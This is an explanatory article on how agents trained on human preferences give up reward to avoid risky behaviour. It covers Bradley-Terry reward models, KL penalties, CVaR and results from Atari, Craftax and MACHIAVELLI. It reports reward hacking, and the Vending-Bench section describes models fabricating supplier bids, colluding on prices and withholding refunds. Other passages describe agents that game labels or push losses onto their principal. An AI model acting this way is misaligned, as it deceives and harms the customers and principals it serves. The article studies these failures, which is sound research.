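# Avoiding preferred but risky behaviour at the cost of reward in agents trained on human preferences

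## Raw reward, human preferences and risk: the terms and one example

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. The reward is a number, which in a video game is usually the score. For many tasks nobody knows how to define a suitable reward, but developers can train the program on human judgement instead. People compare two samples of the program's behaviour and pick the better one, and training makes the program behave more like the samples they pick. ChatGPT, released in 2022, made this method famous.

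An agent trained on human preferences can earn less reward than it could have, because it learns to avoid some behaviour that people would often choose and that earns more on average. It does so either because the behaviour sometimes ends badly or because the data don't make clear what people want. Nobody can tell from the lower reward alone whether something has gone wrong, or where.

### Agents and returns

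The *agent* is the program that acts. Its *policy* is the rule it acts by, a function that takes the current situation and assigns a probability to each available action. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) uses a thermostat as the simplest case. The situation is the room temperature, the actions are heater on and heater off, and the reward is 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of the target. At first the thermostat switches the heater on and off at random. After many attempts it settles on a policy like "on below 70°F, otherwise off".

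One run from start to finish is an *episode*, and the *return* is the total reward over that episode:

$$R = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t r_t$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, $T$ is the number of steps, and the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 1$, the return is a plain sum of the rewards. The policy and the environment can both be random, so one policy can produce different returns in different episodes. The usual aim is to maximise the *expected return*, the mean return over all the episodes the policy could produce.

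Suppose an agent has to cross a headland by one of two routes. The short route runs along the edge of a cliff. The agent has a 0.9 probability of getting across and collecting 100 points, but otherwise it falls and collects 0. The long route goes inland, and the agent always collects 80 points. The expected return of the short route is 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 0 = 90 points, so an agent that maximises expected return takes the short route.

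### Training on comparisons

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) brought preference-based training into deep learning, which uses large neural networks. Earlier researchers had tried the idea on much smaller problems. The 2017 agents played Atari games and moved simulated robots without ever seeing the score.

Three processes ran at the same time. The agent acted, and its behaviour was recorded. A person, the *labeler*, watched two clips from the recordings, each one to two seconds long, and marked one as better, both as equally good, or the pair as impossible to compare. The researchers dropped pairs marked as impossible to compare. A second neural network, the *reward model*, learned to predict the labeler's judgements, and the agent trained on those predictions instead of the score. A labeler typically took three to five seconds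 per pair. The feedback covered less than 1% of what the agent did, and the reward model's predictions covered the rest. Christiano and colleagues asked for comparisons because people gave them far more consistently than absolute ratings.

A comparison is only a choice, though, and the agent needs a number. The bridge is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons of any kind:

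$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}} = \sigma\big(r(A) - r(B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Each clip has a hidden score $r$, and the probability that a labeler prefers clip A to clip B depends only on A's score minus B's. The probability is 50% if the scores are equal, 73% if A leads by 1, and 90% if A leads by 2.2. Chess ratings work the same way, since the difference between two players' ratings determines each player's predicted chance of winning. In the 2017 version, a clip's score is the sum of the predicted rewards over its steps. Fitting the reward model means making the labelers' actual choices as probable as possible, which for each pair means minimising $-\log \sigma(r(\text{chosen}) - r(\text{rejected}))$.

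If labelers compare the two routes and pick the short one nine times out of ten, the fitted scores differ by $\ln 9$, or about 2.2. The short route is then a *preferred but risky behaviour*, because labelers choose it more often than the alternative and it carries a chance of serious failure. The 2.2 is not in points, so the learned scores do not show the ten-point difference between the routes. Adding the same constant to every score does not change the predicted choices. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) also treated the scale of their reward model as arbitrary, resetting it every 100,000 steps to suit the learning algorithm.

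The formula also implies that labelers hardly ever err when one clip is far better. This is false, so Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that the labeler answers at random. Giving each behaviour a single score also rules out circular preferences, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) gives that restriction as a reason for methods that treat preference learning as a game between policies.

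With a reward model in hand, training is ordinary reinforcement learning, with one addition that matters a good deal for language models. There the situation is the user's prompt, the action is the whole answer, and an episode normally ends after one answer. The reward model is a stand-in for human judgement and has errors, and a policy that trains on it for long enough finds them. *Overoptimisation*, or reward hacking, means raising the learned reward by way of such errors while the true quality gets worse. To hold it back, developers charge the policy for moving away from a reference policy, usually the model as it was before this stage of training:

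$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

The first term is the average learned reward of answers $y$ to prompts $x$. The second is the *KL penalty*. The Kullback-Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is zero when the two policies agree and grows as the new policy puts more probability on behaviour that is rare under the reference policy; $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Under this objective, the best policy's probability for each behaviour is the reference probability multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$, rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. If the reference policy picks each route half the time and the short route's learned score is 2.2 higher, the trained policy takes the short route 90% of the time with $\beta = 1$, 55% of the time with $\beta = 10$, and almost always with $\beta =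 0.1$.

Some methods skip the separate reward model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), introduced in 2023, trains the policy directly on pairs of chosen and rejected answers. Lambert describes it as solving the same optimisation problem with fewer components. Preference training, with or without a reward model, is now one of several stages in training a language model, alongside imitation of good answers and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results.

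### Which reward?

People loosely call three different quantities "the reward". *Raw reward* is the score that the environment or task pays out, such as game points, before any correction for safety or human judgement. *Learned reward* is what the reward model predicts. The *true objective* is what the people concerned would want if they had full information, and neither of the other two is guaranteed to match it. The term "true" reward can mislead, because Christiano and colleagues and Ibarz and colleagues both used it for the score built into the game or task, which is raw reward, when they graded their agents.

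That was reasonable for their purpose, which was to test whether an agent could recover a known score from comparisons alone. It often could. With 700 human comparisons per task, the simulated robots nearly matched robots trained on the raw reward. Results were more mixed in the Atari games, which used 5,500 comparisons each, and in Q*bert the agent trained on human labels never learned to beat the first level.

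The 2017 experiments also include one intended and one unintended behaviour that would keep an agent's score down. In Enduro, a racing game that rewards overtaking, Christiano and colleagues used about 1,300 comparisons to teach an agent to drive level with the other cars, which is a poor way to collect points. In Pong, they tried gathering all the comparisons at the start of training. The reward model captured only part of the score, and some agents learned to avoid losing points without learning to win any, so the rallies went on for ever.

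Raw reward can also include penalties that human labels don't reflect. The standard robot tasks deduct points for large torques, that is, for driving the motors hard. Christiano and colleagues removed this deduction because a person watching a clip cannot see torque.

### Chance and ignorance

The agent at the cliff may face two kinds of uncertainty that call for different remedies. *Outcome risk*, or aleatoric uncertainty, is chance variation in what happens when the agent carries out a behaviour. After ten thousand crossings, the agent can estimate the odds of a fall almost exactly, but it still falls one time in ten. *Reward uncertainty*, a form of epistemic uncertainty, is doubt about how good a behaviour is. If nine out of ten labelers favour the short route, the share in the wider population could be 60% or 99%; a thousand comparisons would narrow the estimate to within about two percentage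 points. CVaR, defined below, addresses outcome risk, while a conservative reward model addresses reward uncertainty by lowering its reward estimates where they are uncertain.

*Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) points out that the line between the two depends on the model, because a richer model may explain what a simpler one treats as noise. Suppose gusts of wind cause all the falls and the agent gets a wind gauge. It can then take the short route on calm days and the long one on windy days, for a mean reward of 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 80 = 98 and never less than 80. So some of the reward that an agent without the gauge appears to give up for safety is lost because it can't tell which days are windy.

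More data does not always reduce ignorance, because it may come from the wrong place. Young (2026) proves this in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* with a small construction. A hidden coin toss decides the label at one location, while all the training data come from another location, where the labels have nothing to do with the coin. No amount of that data reduces the uncertainty about the first location, but a single observation there removes it. The same would hold on the headland if every comparison showed inland walks. Ten thousand comparisons might settle which inland walk people like best without showing what they think of the cliff.

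### The worst tenth and the ten-point gap

The mean treats a fall as ten lost points spread over every crossing. Someone who cares about the bad days separately needs another measure, and a common one is *conditional value at risk*, or CVaR: the average of the worst share of outcomes. Mead, Costen and colleagues (2025), in *Return Capping*, define it for the return $Z$ of an episode in two steps:

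$$\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha(Z) = \min\{z : P(Z \le z) \ge \alpha\}, \qquad \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(Z) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\int_0^\alpha \mathrm{VaR}_x(Z)\,dx$$

In practice, the CVaR at level $\alpha$ is the mean reward of the worst share $\alpha$ of episodes. On the short route, the worst 10% of episodes are all falls, so the CVaR at 10% is 0. On the long route, it is 80 because every episode earns 80.

| | Short route | Long route |
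|---|---|---|
| Points | 100 (probability 0.9) or 0 (probability 0.1) | always 80 |
| Mean | 90 | 80 |
| CVaR at 10% | 0 | 80 |
| CVaR at 20% | 50 | 80 |
| CVaR at 50% | 80 | 80 |

At 100%, CVaR is the mean. The two routes tie at 50%, so a person favours the long route only if they consider less than the worst half of outcomes. A simpler formula for CVaR, the mean of all returns at or below $\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha$, is reliable only for continuous outcomes. For the short route at 20%, that threshold is 100, so the formula gives 90 and understates the risk from the cliff.

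Mead and colleagues tested agents on a maze with the same structure. Each step costs one point and the goal pays 10. The shortest path takes 6 steps but passes a guard, who adds or subtracts a random amount that averages zero and has a standard deviation of 30. Avoiding the guard takes 14 steps. The short path therefore earns 4 points on average, but around −40 over the worst fifth of episodes. The detour always earns −4.

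The *reward gap* is how much less raw reward a cautious agent gets than an agent that maximises raw reward. In the maze, the gap is 8 points. On the headland, an agent that takes the long route has a gap of 90 − 80 = 10 points, which has three possible explanations.

The score may leave out some of the harm a fall does. It gives a fall 0, the same as never setting out, which is too high if the agent is a robot that breaks when it falls. If a fall were really worth less than −100, the long route would also have the higher mean, and the gap would come from the scoring.

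The agent may instead be too cautious. If a fall does no harm beyond the wasted trip, only the points matter, and the agent gives up about 10,000 of them over a thousand crossings.

Alternatively, the labels may not reflect what people want. Labelers alarmed by a figure on a cliff edge may have marked down a route they would have been happy to take if they had known the odds of a fall, and the agent then learned the detour from their mistake. A clip of one or two seconds may also stop before the fall, so labelers who saw only confident walking may have preferred a route that they would not want anyone to take if they had full information.

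## Why avoiding a risky behaviour lowers the score

The ten-point gap on the headland follows from a general rule. Write $J(\pi)$ for the expected return of a policy $\pi$, counted in raw reward, and let $\pi^*$ be a policy that makes it as large as possible. Then, by definition,

$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) \quad \text{for every policy } \pi$$

An agent that avoids part of what $\pi^*$ does can at best match its score. It matches only if some other behaviour pays equally well, for example if a second path across the headland also averaged 90 points. Otherwise it scores less, and the reward gap is the difference:

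$$G(\pi) = J(\pi^*) - J(\pi) \ge 0$$

Avoiding the cliff lowers the score by 10 points per crossing, whether the agent learned to do so from labelers or a programmer forbade the short route. An agent that takes the long route on a fraction $p$ of its crossings scores an average of $10p$ points less per crossing, so even occasional caution lowers the mean.

The rule holds only for mean returns. On one crossing in ten the short route earns nothing, and the cautious agent scores 80 points more. Returns on the short route have a standard deviation of 30 points, so a comparison over a handful of crossings can easily show the cautious agent ahead. It takes about 36 crossings to reduce the standard error of the mean to 5 points, half the gap between the two routes' mean returns.

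### What a fall has to cost

Suppose the true objective is raw reward minus a cost that the score omits. If $C(\pi)$ is the expected uncounted cost per episode, the policy's true value is

$$U(\pi) = J(\pi) - C(\pi)$$

A cautious policy $\pi_c$ is then better than $\pi^*$ exactly when the cost it avoids is larger than the reward it gives up:

$$C(\pi^*) - C(\pi_c) > G(\pi_c)$$

On the headland, the score leaves out only the damage from falls, which happen on a tenth of short crossings. If each fall does damage worth $c$ points, the long route avoids an average loss of $0.1c$ but scores 10 points less, so it is better overall only if $c$ is more than 100. If the agent is a robot and a fall means repairs worth 150 points, the short route is worth 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × (0 − 150) = 75 on average, while the long route is still worth 80. With repairs worth 50 points, the short route would be worth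 85, and the detour would be a mistake. In both cases the average score is 90 for the short route and 80 for the long one, because the score doesn't include repairs.

The break-even cost is very sensitive to the probability of a fall. If that probability is $q$, the short route averages $100(1-q)$ points, the gap is $20 - 100q$, and the break-even cost is $20/q - 100$:

| Probability of a fall | Mean score, short route | Reward gap of the long route | Break-even cost of a fall |
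|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80 | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| 5% | 95 | 15 | 300 |
| 1% | 99 | 19 | 1,900 |
| 0.1% | 99.9 | 19.9 | 19,900 |

As falls get rarer, an agent loses more points on average by being cautious, and a fall must be worse to justify that caution. Rare falls are also hard to measure. If the probability of a fall is 1% per crossing, an agent has a 37% chance of making a hundred crossings without falling, and the short route would then look perfectly safe from its records.

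### Costs that arrive after the episode ends

A fall on the headland scores 0 because it ends the trip, and the score leaves out the repair bill that comes later. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) analyses this kind of omission mathematically. In the paper, an agent acts on behalf of a person, the *principal*, and holds a budget that grows with every gain and shrinks with every loss. The episode stops when the budget reaches zero. The agent therefore cannot lose more than its budget $b$, so an outcome worth $R$ counts as $\max(-b, R)$. This is similar to limited liability in company law, under which shareholders of a bankrupt firm lose their stake but do not owe its debts.

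Their example is an AI assistant whose budget is the user's patience. A satisfied user is worth 10, a neutral one 1, a dissatisfied one −20 and a very dissatisfied one −100. The assistant has one reply left and a budget of 10.

| Reply | Possible outcomes | True mean | Mean as the agent counts it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for more detail | always 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Moderate answer | 10 (90%) or −20 (10%) | 7 | 8 |
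| Extremely detailed answer | 10 (95%) or −100 (5%) | 4.5 | 9 |

Because its losses are capped at 10, the assistant picks the extremely detailed answer, even though that answer has the worst possible outcome and a lower true mean than the moderate one. This choice correctly maximises the return that its designers gave it. When the bad outcome occurs, the assistant loses 10 points and the principal bears the other 90.

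Increasing the penalty has no effect here, because an agent with a budget of 10 still counts an outcome worth −1,000 as −10. Jarne Ornia and colleagues prove that the principal can sometimes get around this by raising the reward for outcomes that the dangerous action never produces. In the example, only the request for more detail leads to a neutral user, so raising the reward for a neutral user from 1 to anything above 9 makes the assistant ask. However, the principal would have been better off with the moderate answer.

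The same accounting can make an agent cautious. With a small budget and many rounds left, it chooses actions that keep the episode going, because stopping forfeits all later rewards. It then earns less on the current step but more over the whole episode. The lower reward on that step is not a reward gap, because a reward gap compares returns over whole episodes.

Jarne Ornia and colleagues also informally tested five language models from around early 2025 on a gambling game. The player starts with $1 and has three rounds. A silver coin always pays $1, a golden coin wins or loses $10 with equal probability, and play stops if the money runs out. The golden coin averages zero per flip, but because the player never has to pay a debt, starting with gold gives an expected final balance of about $6.88, against $6.50 for starting with silver. Three reasoning models chose gold when the prompt allowed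 them as much computation as they needed, and silver when told to answer fast. Two models without extended reasoning chose silver. The same calculation can be extended to a principal who has to pay the debts. The gold-first strategy would leave that person with $1.25 on average, while three silver flips would leave $4 for certain, so the reasoning models' choice when given more computation would be worse for the principal.

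More recent agents show the same pattern in simulated business. In Vending-Bench, a test by Andon Labs, models run competing vending machines for a simulated year. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 reached a record mean balance of $11,182 while fabricating supplier bids, breaking agreements with rivals and ignoring complaints that should have led to refunds. Eugene Soltes and Harper Jung gave agents a similar task without telling them to cut corners or to avoid doing so. Harvard (2026) reported that these agents withheld refunds and colluded on prices, which Soltes considers deliberate. A year-end bank balance does not include the later sales lost when customers don't come back.

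### Agents that fall short of the best policy

The inequality compares a cautious policy with the best possible one. In a complicated game nobody has the best possible policy. Researchers have two trained agents, and each falls some way short of the best policy of its kind. Call the shortfall of the reward-trained agent $s$ and that of the cautious agent $s_c$, and let $\pi_c^*$ be the best policy that avoids the behaviour. Then

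$$\text{measured gap} = \big[J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_c^*)\big] + s_c - s$$

The term in square brackets is the reward lost to avoidance itself, and it is never negative. The measured gap can be negative if the agent is clumsy. An agent that falls on 30% of its short crossings averages 70 points, so it would gain 10 by going inland.

Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2021), in *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?*, found a case where avoiding immoral actions lowered the score very little. They annotated the source code of 25 text adventures from the 1980s, labelling every immoral action with a severity from 1 to 3. Then they gave a game-playing agent an artificial conscience, which lowered the estimated value of immoral actions so far that it effectively banned them. When the conscience used these labels, the agent's immorality score per episode fell from 3.13 to 0.13, while its average progress through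 the games fell only from 3.68% to 3.52%. Progress rose from 12% to 15% in *Zork III* but halved in *Zork I*.

But the agents reached less than 4% completion. Expert walkthroughs that finish the games have an immorality score of 14.12, and 17.2% of the actions that earn points in them are immoral. An agent that could finish the games could therefore lose far more points by behaving well, so the tiny gap in 2021 mostly reflects how weak the agents were.

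Caution can also lower the score more than necessary. An agent that avoids the cliff may never look for a safe footpath halfway up the slope. If that path scores 88, avoiding falls accounts for only 2 points of the measured 10-point gap, and poor exploration accounts for the other 8. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes this as a typical failure of risk-averse agents, which explore conservatively, settle on poor policies and sometimes never reach the goal. Its method directs the agent towards places where the reward might be high and the harm might be low, and weights harm more heavily whenever it exceeds the limit.

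Sometimes a cautious agent scores lower because it is worse at the task. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 behaved better than Opus 4.7 on Vending-Bench but earned less. Its honesty could explain the lower earnings, but *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* also reports that it often left its machine mostly empty and refused to cut the price of a Coke after sales had stopped. At a lower reasoning effort setting, it did much better, but still worse than Opus 4.7.

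### A price that every method paid

If several different ways of training a cautious agent all lower its score by the same amount, bad training is a less likely explanation for the loss. Singh, Ghasemi and Crowley (2026) made such a comparison in *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions*, using Craftax, a survival game in which the agent gathers resources and makes tools. One of their rules forbade killing harmless creatures such as cows, which are easy food, but the agent could grow plants instead.

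Without the rule, the agent scored 37.05 and killed a harmless creature in 95% of episodes. The researchers trained agents with four methods, ranging from plain penalties to a limit on violations within each episode. Whenever violations came close to zero, the score fell by 5 to 6 points, to about 84% of the original, whichever method they used. This is good evidence that the loss comes from the game rather than the training method, since cows are worth points that farming does not fully replace.

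An agent allowed one kill per episode scored 34.2, against 30.9 for an agent allowed none. Raising the limit to two or four kills brought no further gain, so Singh and colleagues conclude that most of the temptation lies in the first violation. The agents allowed at least one kill still scored about 3 points below the unconstrained agent. An approximation in the training method may explain this gap, since the researchers measured a bias of up to 3 or 4 points from it.

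Another rule forbade attacks on hostile creatures more than five tiles away. The unconstrained agent made such attacks on only about 1.4 steps in 100,000, so obeying the rule should not have lowered the score. One cautious agent still lost about 1.5 points and was no safer. It had learned its scoring rule from comparisons of recorded episodes that contained almost no violations, and that scoring rule ranked an episode with three violations above one with a single violation. The loss was smaller than the spread between training runs and may be due to chance, but the ranking is clearly wrong.

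### The MACHIAVELLI games

MACHIAVELLI is a benchmark of 134 text games that Pan and colleagues released in 2023. The player reads a scene and picks from a list of actions, and annotations record whether each action involves deception, killing, theft or other violations. Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, trained an agent for points on each of ten games and then tried to make it behave better without retraining it. They trained classifiers to recognise each kind of violation and mixed the classifier's choice of action with the agent's own:

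$$\pi(a) = (1-\alpha)\,P_{\text{agent}}(a) + \alpha\,P_{\text{classifier}}(a)$$

With $\alpha = 0$ the trained agent alone chooses the actions, and with $\alpha = 1$ the classifier does. The comparison also includes an agent with the earlier kind of artificial conscience, which penalises actions that look harmful while the agent is learning the game, and an "oracle" that uses the benchmark's annotations to pick actions that keep violations down. Points are given as a percentage of those available, and violations are relative to random play.

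| Agent | Points | Violations (random play = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Trained for points | 29.67 | 162 |
| Artificial conscience during training | 27.65 | 106 |
| Shaped afterwards, α = 0.2 | 19.2 | 106 |
| Shaped afterwards, α = 0.5 | 15.6 | 100 |
| Shaped afterwards, α = 1 | 11.9 | 95 |
| Oracle | 13.1 | 82 |
| Random play | 11.98 | 100 |

Training for points raised violations to 62% above random play, so harm and points tend to rise together in these games. But the trade-off is far from linear. The agent with the conscience scored 2 points (7%) lower and avoided nine tenths of those extra violations. Going from there to half shaping lowers the score by another 12 points and removes only about 6 more units of violation.

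The score an agent loses depends on the method as well as on how many violations it avoids. Light shaping, with α = 0.2, reduced violations to the same level as the conscience did but left the agent with 8 fewer points. This is probably because an agent with a conscience learns the game and the restrictions together and can find other ways to score, whereas shaping interrupts an agent that has already learned its route. Mixing at α = 0.2 amounts to letting the classifier choose one action in five, so the agent has about an 11% chance of making ten choices in a row without interference.

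An experiment with the steering reversed supports this. Mujtaba and colleagues used the same classifiers to push the points-trained agent towards violations, which should have lowered its score very little if good behaviour were the cause of the loss. At α = 0.8, the agent scored 14.4 points when steered towards harm and 13.0 when steered away from it. At α = 0.2, it scored 19.3 and 19.2. Over nine tenths of the loss appeared in both directions, so most of it must come from overriding a trained agent.

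The classifiers also raised many false alarms. The one for killing caught 94% of the real cases, but judging by its published accuracy figures, only about one in nine of the choices it flagged involved a killing. An agent that follows such a classifier also avoids harmless actions and loses any points they would have earned.

Full shaping scores no better than chance because it selects actions using only the classifier, which estimates whether an action is harmful and has no information about whether it advances the game. The fall from 29.67 to 11.9 therefore reflects the loss of all the agent's skill at the game, and doesn't measure how many points an agent must give up to act ethically.

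The violation totals are averages over agents that were each shaped to avoid a single kind of violation. Full shaping cut killing from 162 to 50 and intended harm from 172 to 47 in the agents shaped to avoid those behaviours. The total fell by a smaller share, from 162 to 95, probably because the alternative to one violation in these games is often another, so an agent that avoids killing may lie instead.

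The agents that sought points had imperfect labels or none, and the oracle, which had perfect labels, did not seek points. It is therefore still unknown how many points an agent that plays these games well would lose by avoiding harm. It would probably lose some, because Mujtaba and colleagues found scenes in which the player must commit a violation to progress.

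## Why human labels favour or punish risky behaviour

Preference data can train an agent to risk the cliff or avoid it. Suppose labelers watch one run of each route across the headland and pick the run that ended better. The short route wins unless the agent falls, which happens in 10% of runs, so it gets 90% of the labels. Its learned score is again higher than the other route's by ln 9, or about 2.2.

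That figure does not depend on how bad a fall is. A fall earns 0 points, 80 fewer than the long route. If it earned 8,000 fewer, the short route would average 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × (80 − 8,000) = −702 points, and nobody who knew the odds would take it. The labels would still be the same, because a fall loses one comparison however low it scores.

### What a comparison leaves out

A reward model that is given the outcome of each run does a little better, because it can score falls separately. If the long route scores 0, a safe short crossing scores $a$ and a fall scores $-b$, the short route is better only if $0.9a > 0.1b$, or $b < 9a$. In points, $b$ is $4a$ when a fall loses 80, which favours the short route, and $400a$ when it loses 8,000, which favours the long one. The labels show that $a$ and $b$ are both positive, which is not enough to choose a route.

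In principle, labelers' mistakes could reveal how much better one outcome is than another, since the Bradley-Terry model assumes that people err less often when the difference is large. Suppose one unit of learned score is worth 10 points. Labelers would then prefer a safe short crossing to the long route 88% of the time, and the long route to a fall 99.97% of the time. To tell an 80-point fall from an 8,000-point one, a developer would have to notice that labelers pick the fall about once in 3,000 comparisons rather than never. The reward model that Ibarz and colleagues used for Atari games could not capture this distinction because it assumed a 10% chance of a random answer. That assumption caps every predicted probability at 95%, so the model's predictions are nearly the same for all large differences.

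Labels also don't record the size of a difference in ordinary points. Ibarz and colleagues observed that comparing 10 points with 11 produces the same label as comparing 10 with 100. The reward model can learn the difference only if its training data happens to include pairs that link the two through rewards in between.

Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, prove that no training method can always find the best model from comparisons alone. For example, two language models might differ on only two prompts. Model A avoids a dangerous medical mistake on the first, and model B avoids a spelling mistake on the second. A developer who cares more about the medicine and one who cares more about the spelling would label each pair of answers the same way. The training method gets the same data from both developers and has to return the same model, so one of them gets the wrong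 model. Bradley-Terry scores don't help, because nearly everyone would choose the corrected answer in both cases. Real datasets also tend to contain only one comparison for each pair of answers, so they don't show how often people would choose each answer.

One remedy is to ask labellers how much they would pay to replace the worse answer with the better one. Five labellers gave over 25,000 such judgements, and reported that each took roughly 6–10% longer than a plain comparison. In one test, labellers also said which they preferred overall of two models that differed on only three prompts. Training on the amounts favoured the model they preferred in 90% of 401 cases, against 83% for DPO, which uses only the choices between answers.

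A full training run gave a more mixed result. Training with amounts produced the preferred answer 51.6% of the time, compared with 51.1% without them. When each case was weighted by its price, training with amounts led 56.7% to 52.8%, but it trailed 55.6% to 66.7% on questions of style. An agent near a cliff should make the same trade-off and get the highest-stakes cases right first. However, the labelers never paid the amounts they named, and the tests compared finished answers rather than gambles.

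Comparisons put cautious behaviour at a particular disadvantage. If the long route loses nine comparisons by 20 points each and wins the tenth, its record is the same whether it wins by 80 points or by 8,000. In *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025) use a term from voting theory, "compromise candidate", for an option that does well across all cases together but often loses head to head. They prove that even with unlimited, error-free comparisons, a training method can produce a model that is worse than the best one available by a factor that grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of strategies the model can choose from.

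Zhao and colleagues' practical example is backtracking, where a language model goes back over its own reasoning to look for mistakes. Backtracking takes time on every problem but helps only when there is a mistake to find. For each of 50 mathematics and reasoning questions, they paired a correct answer that backtracked with a correct answer that did not. The labeler, Gemini 2.0 Pro, chose the direct answer in a substantial majority of pairs, whether it had detailed instructions or was simply asked to pick the better answer. Because the labeler was a language model, people might choose differently. The test also left out cases in which backtracking corrects a wrong answer, since both answers were always correct. A labeler who saw a risky shortcut only when it succeeded would likewise prefer it to a longer, safer route.

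A few ratings on a meaningful scale would fix much of the problem. With $m$ strategies, a number of ratings proportional to $(\log m)^2$ is enough to keep the shortfall below a fixed factor, according to a theorem that Zhao and colleagues take from research on voting. They suggest that labelers could flag especially bad answers, which in the headland example would be the falls.

### Punished deaths and easy hits

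Labellers can also make an agent too cautious, as they did in the experiments of Ibarz and colleagues. These agents first imitated an expert's recorded play in nine Atari games, then trained on comparisons of clips lasting about 1.7 seconds. The largest runs used 6,800 labels, 500 at the start and the rest spread over training. In most runs, a program picked the clip with more game points. In the others, the labellers were human contractors who knew nothing about reinforcement learning and were told to judge only the outcome visible in the clip. The researchers ran each setting with program labels three times, but each setting with human labels only once.

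Human labels worked about as well as synthetic ones in most games, and better in Beamrider. They did clearly worse in Montezuma's Revenge, Pong and Breakout.

In Montezuma's Revenge, the player explores a temple full of traps. Deaths do not lower the score, but the human labeler punished them, and the agent became passive. A character that stands still stays alive but collects no treasure. Points are so rare that neither clip in a typical pair contains any, so a death was probably often the most striking difference between the clips.

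Punishing deaths was not necessarily a mistake. The synthetic labeler also applied a penalty when an episode ended, in every game except Pong. In Seaquest, where the player's submarine has to surface for air, that penalty was too small. The agent never learned to surface, because it gained more reward from the extra time shooting enemies than the penalty took away. The agent avoided death too little in Seaquest and too much in the other game, and comparisons are a poor way to specify how much a death should count.

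In Pong and Breakout, the human labelers cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring. The agent then sometimes dropped the ball on purpose to get an easy hit when play restarted. The labels encouraged this behaviour, which loses points, because they rewarded what looked like competent play.

People can also prefer a robot movement that looks better over one that earns more reward. In a study for *Residual Reward Models* (2025), five volunteers compared clips with the total reward shown above each animation. Most of them still chose the lower-scoring movement when the higher-scoring one looked clumsy or indirect.

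Labelling mistakes also contributed to the Atari results. Ibarz and colleagues found that the human labellers got 5–10% of comparisons wrong. They then added errors to the synthetic labels, and error rates of this size did little harm in most games but a great deal in Montezuma's Revenge. The poor result in that game therefore has at least two causes, and a single run with human labels cannot show how much each contributed or how much was luck.

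Labelling errors do not always cancel out. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) examined two datasets of human judgements and found that inconsistent answers leaned in particular directions. When they removed the most inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on harm flipped for 18.6% of prompts. The usual 10% allowance for random answers does not correct errors like these.

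### Three models of what labelers judge

The contractors had instructions to judge only what they saw, but they also seem to have judged where the agent was heading. Ibarz and colleagues noticed that the human labeler preferred clips where the agent seemed to explore in particular directions. The labeler may have meant this as encouragement, but the agent got stuck in places with a high learned reward and repeated useless movements there.

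A reward model can learn the right lesson from a label only if it assumes correctly what the labeler was judging. The usual assumption is that labelers add up the reward visible in the clip, which researchers call its *partial return*. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, proposed that people judge *regret* instead, meaning how far the agent's decisions fell short of the best ones. A third model, from Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, adds the labeler's beliefs about how well the agent will act. All three keep the Bradley-Terry formula and change only the score $S$ of a clip $A$:

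$$S_{\text{partial}}(A) = \sum_t r_t$$

$$S_{\text{regret}}(A) = -\sum_t \big[V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t,a_t)\big]$$

$$S_{\text{belief}}(A) = \sum_t \big[Q^{\pi_b}(s_t,a_t) - V^{\pi_b}(s_t)\big]$$

$Q^*(s,a)$ is the expected return if the agent takes action $a$ in situation $s$ and acts perfectly afterwards, and $V^*(s)$ is the expected return if it acts perfectly from $s$ onwards. $Q^{\pi_b}$ and $V^{\pi_b}$ are the same quantities for $\pi_b$, the policy that the labeler believes the agent will follow. The bracket in the last formula is the action's *advantage*, which is how much better the action is than what that policy would do on average. If the labeler believes the agent acts perfectly, the belief-based score equals the regret score. These formulas omit discounting and a factor that sets how consistent labelers are.

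The models give very different results for the headland. The table shows how many points higher the labeler rates the short route than the long one. It treats the whole crossing as one action and assumes that a skilled agent falls 10% of the time, but that the labeler in the last row expects this agent to fall 30% of the time.

| What the labeler judges | Short crossing succeeds | Short crossing ends in a fall |
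|---|---|---|
| Partial return | +20 | −80 |
| Regret | +10 | +10 |
| Advantage, expecting 30% falls | −10 | −10 |

Luck affects the preferences of a labeler who judges partial return. A labeler who judges regret prefers the short route even after watching the agent fall, because taking that route was the right decision given the odds. A labeler who has doubts about the agent prefers the long route even after watching a perfect crossing.

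Partial return also ignores what happens after the clip. Knox and colleagues illustrate this with two cars near a brick wall. One is speeding towards the wall when its clip ends, just before the crash. The other avoids a crash but gets scraped and loses some reward. A labeler who adds up the visible reward prefers the first car, but one who judges regret prefers the second.

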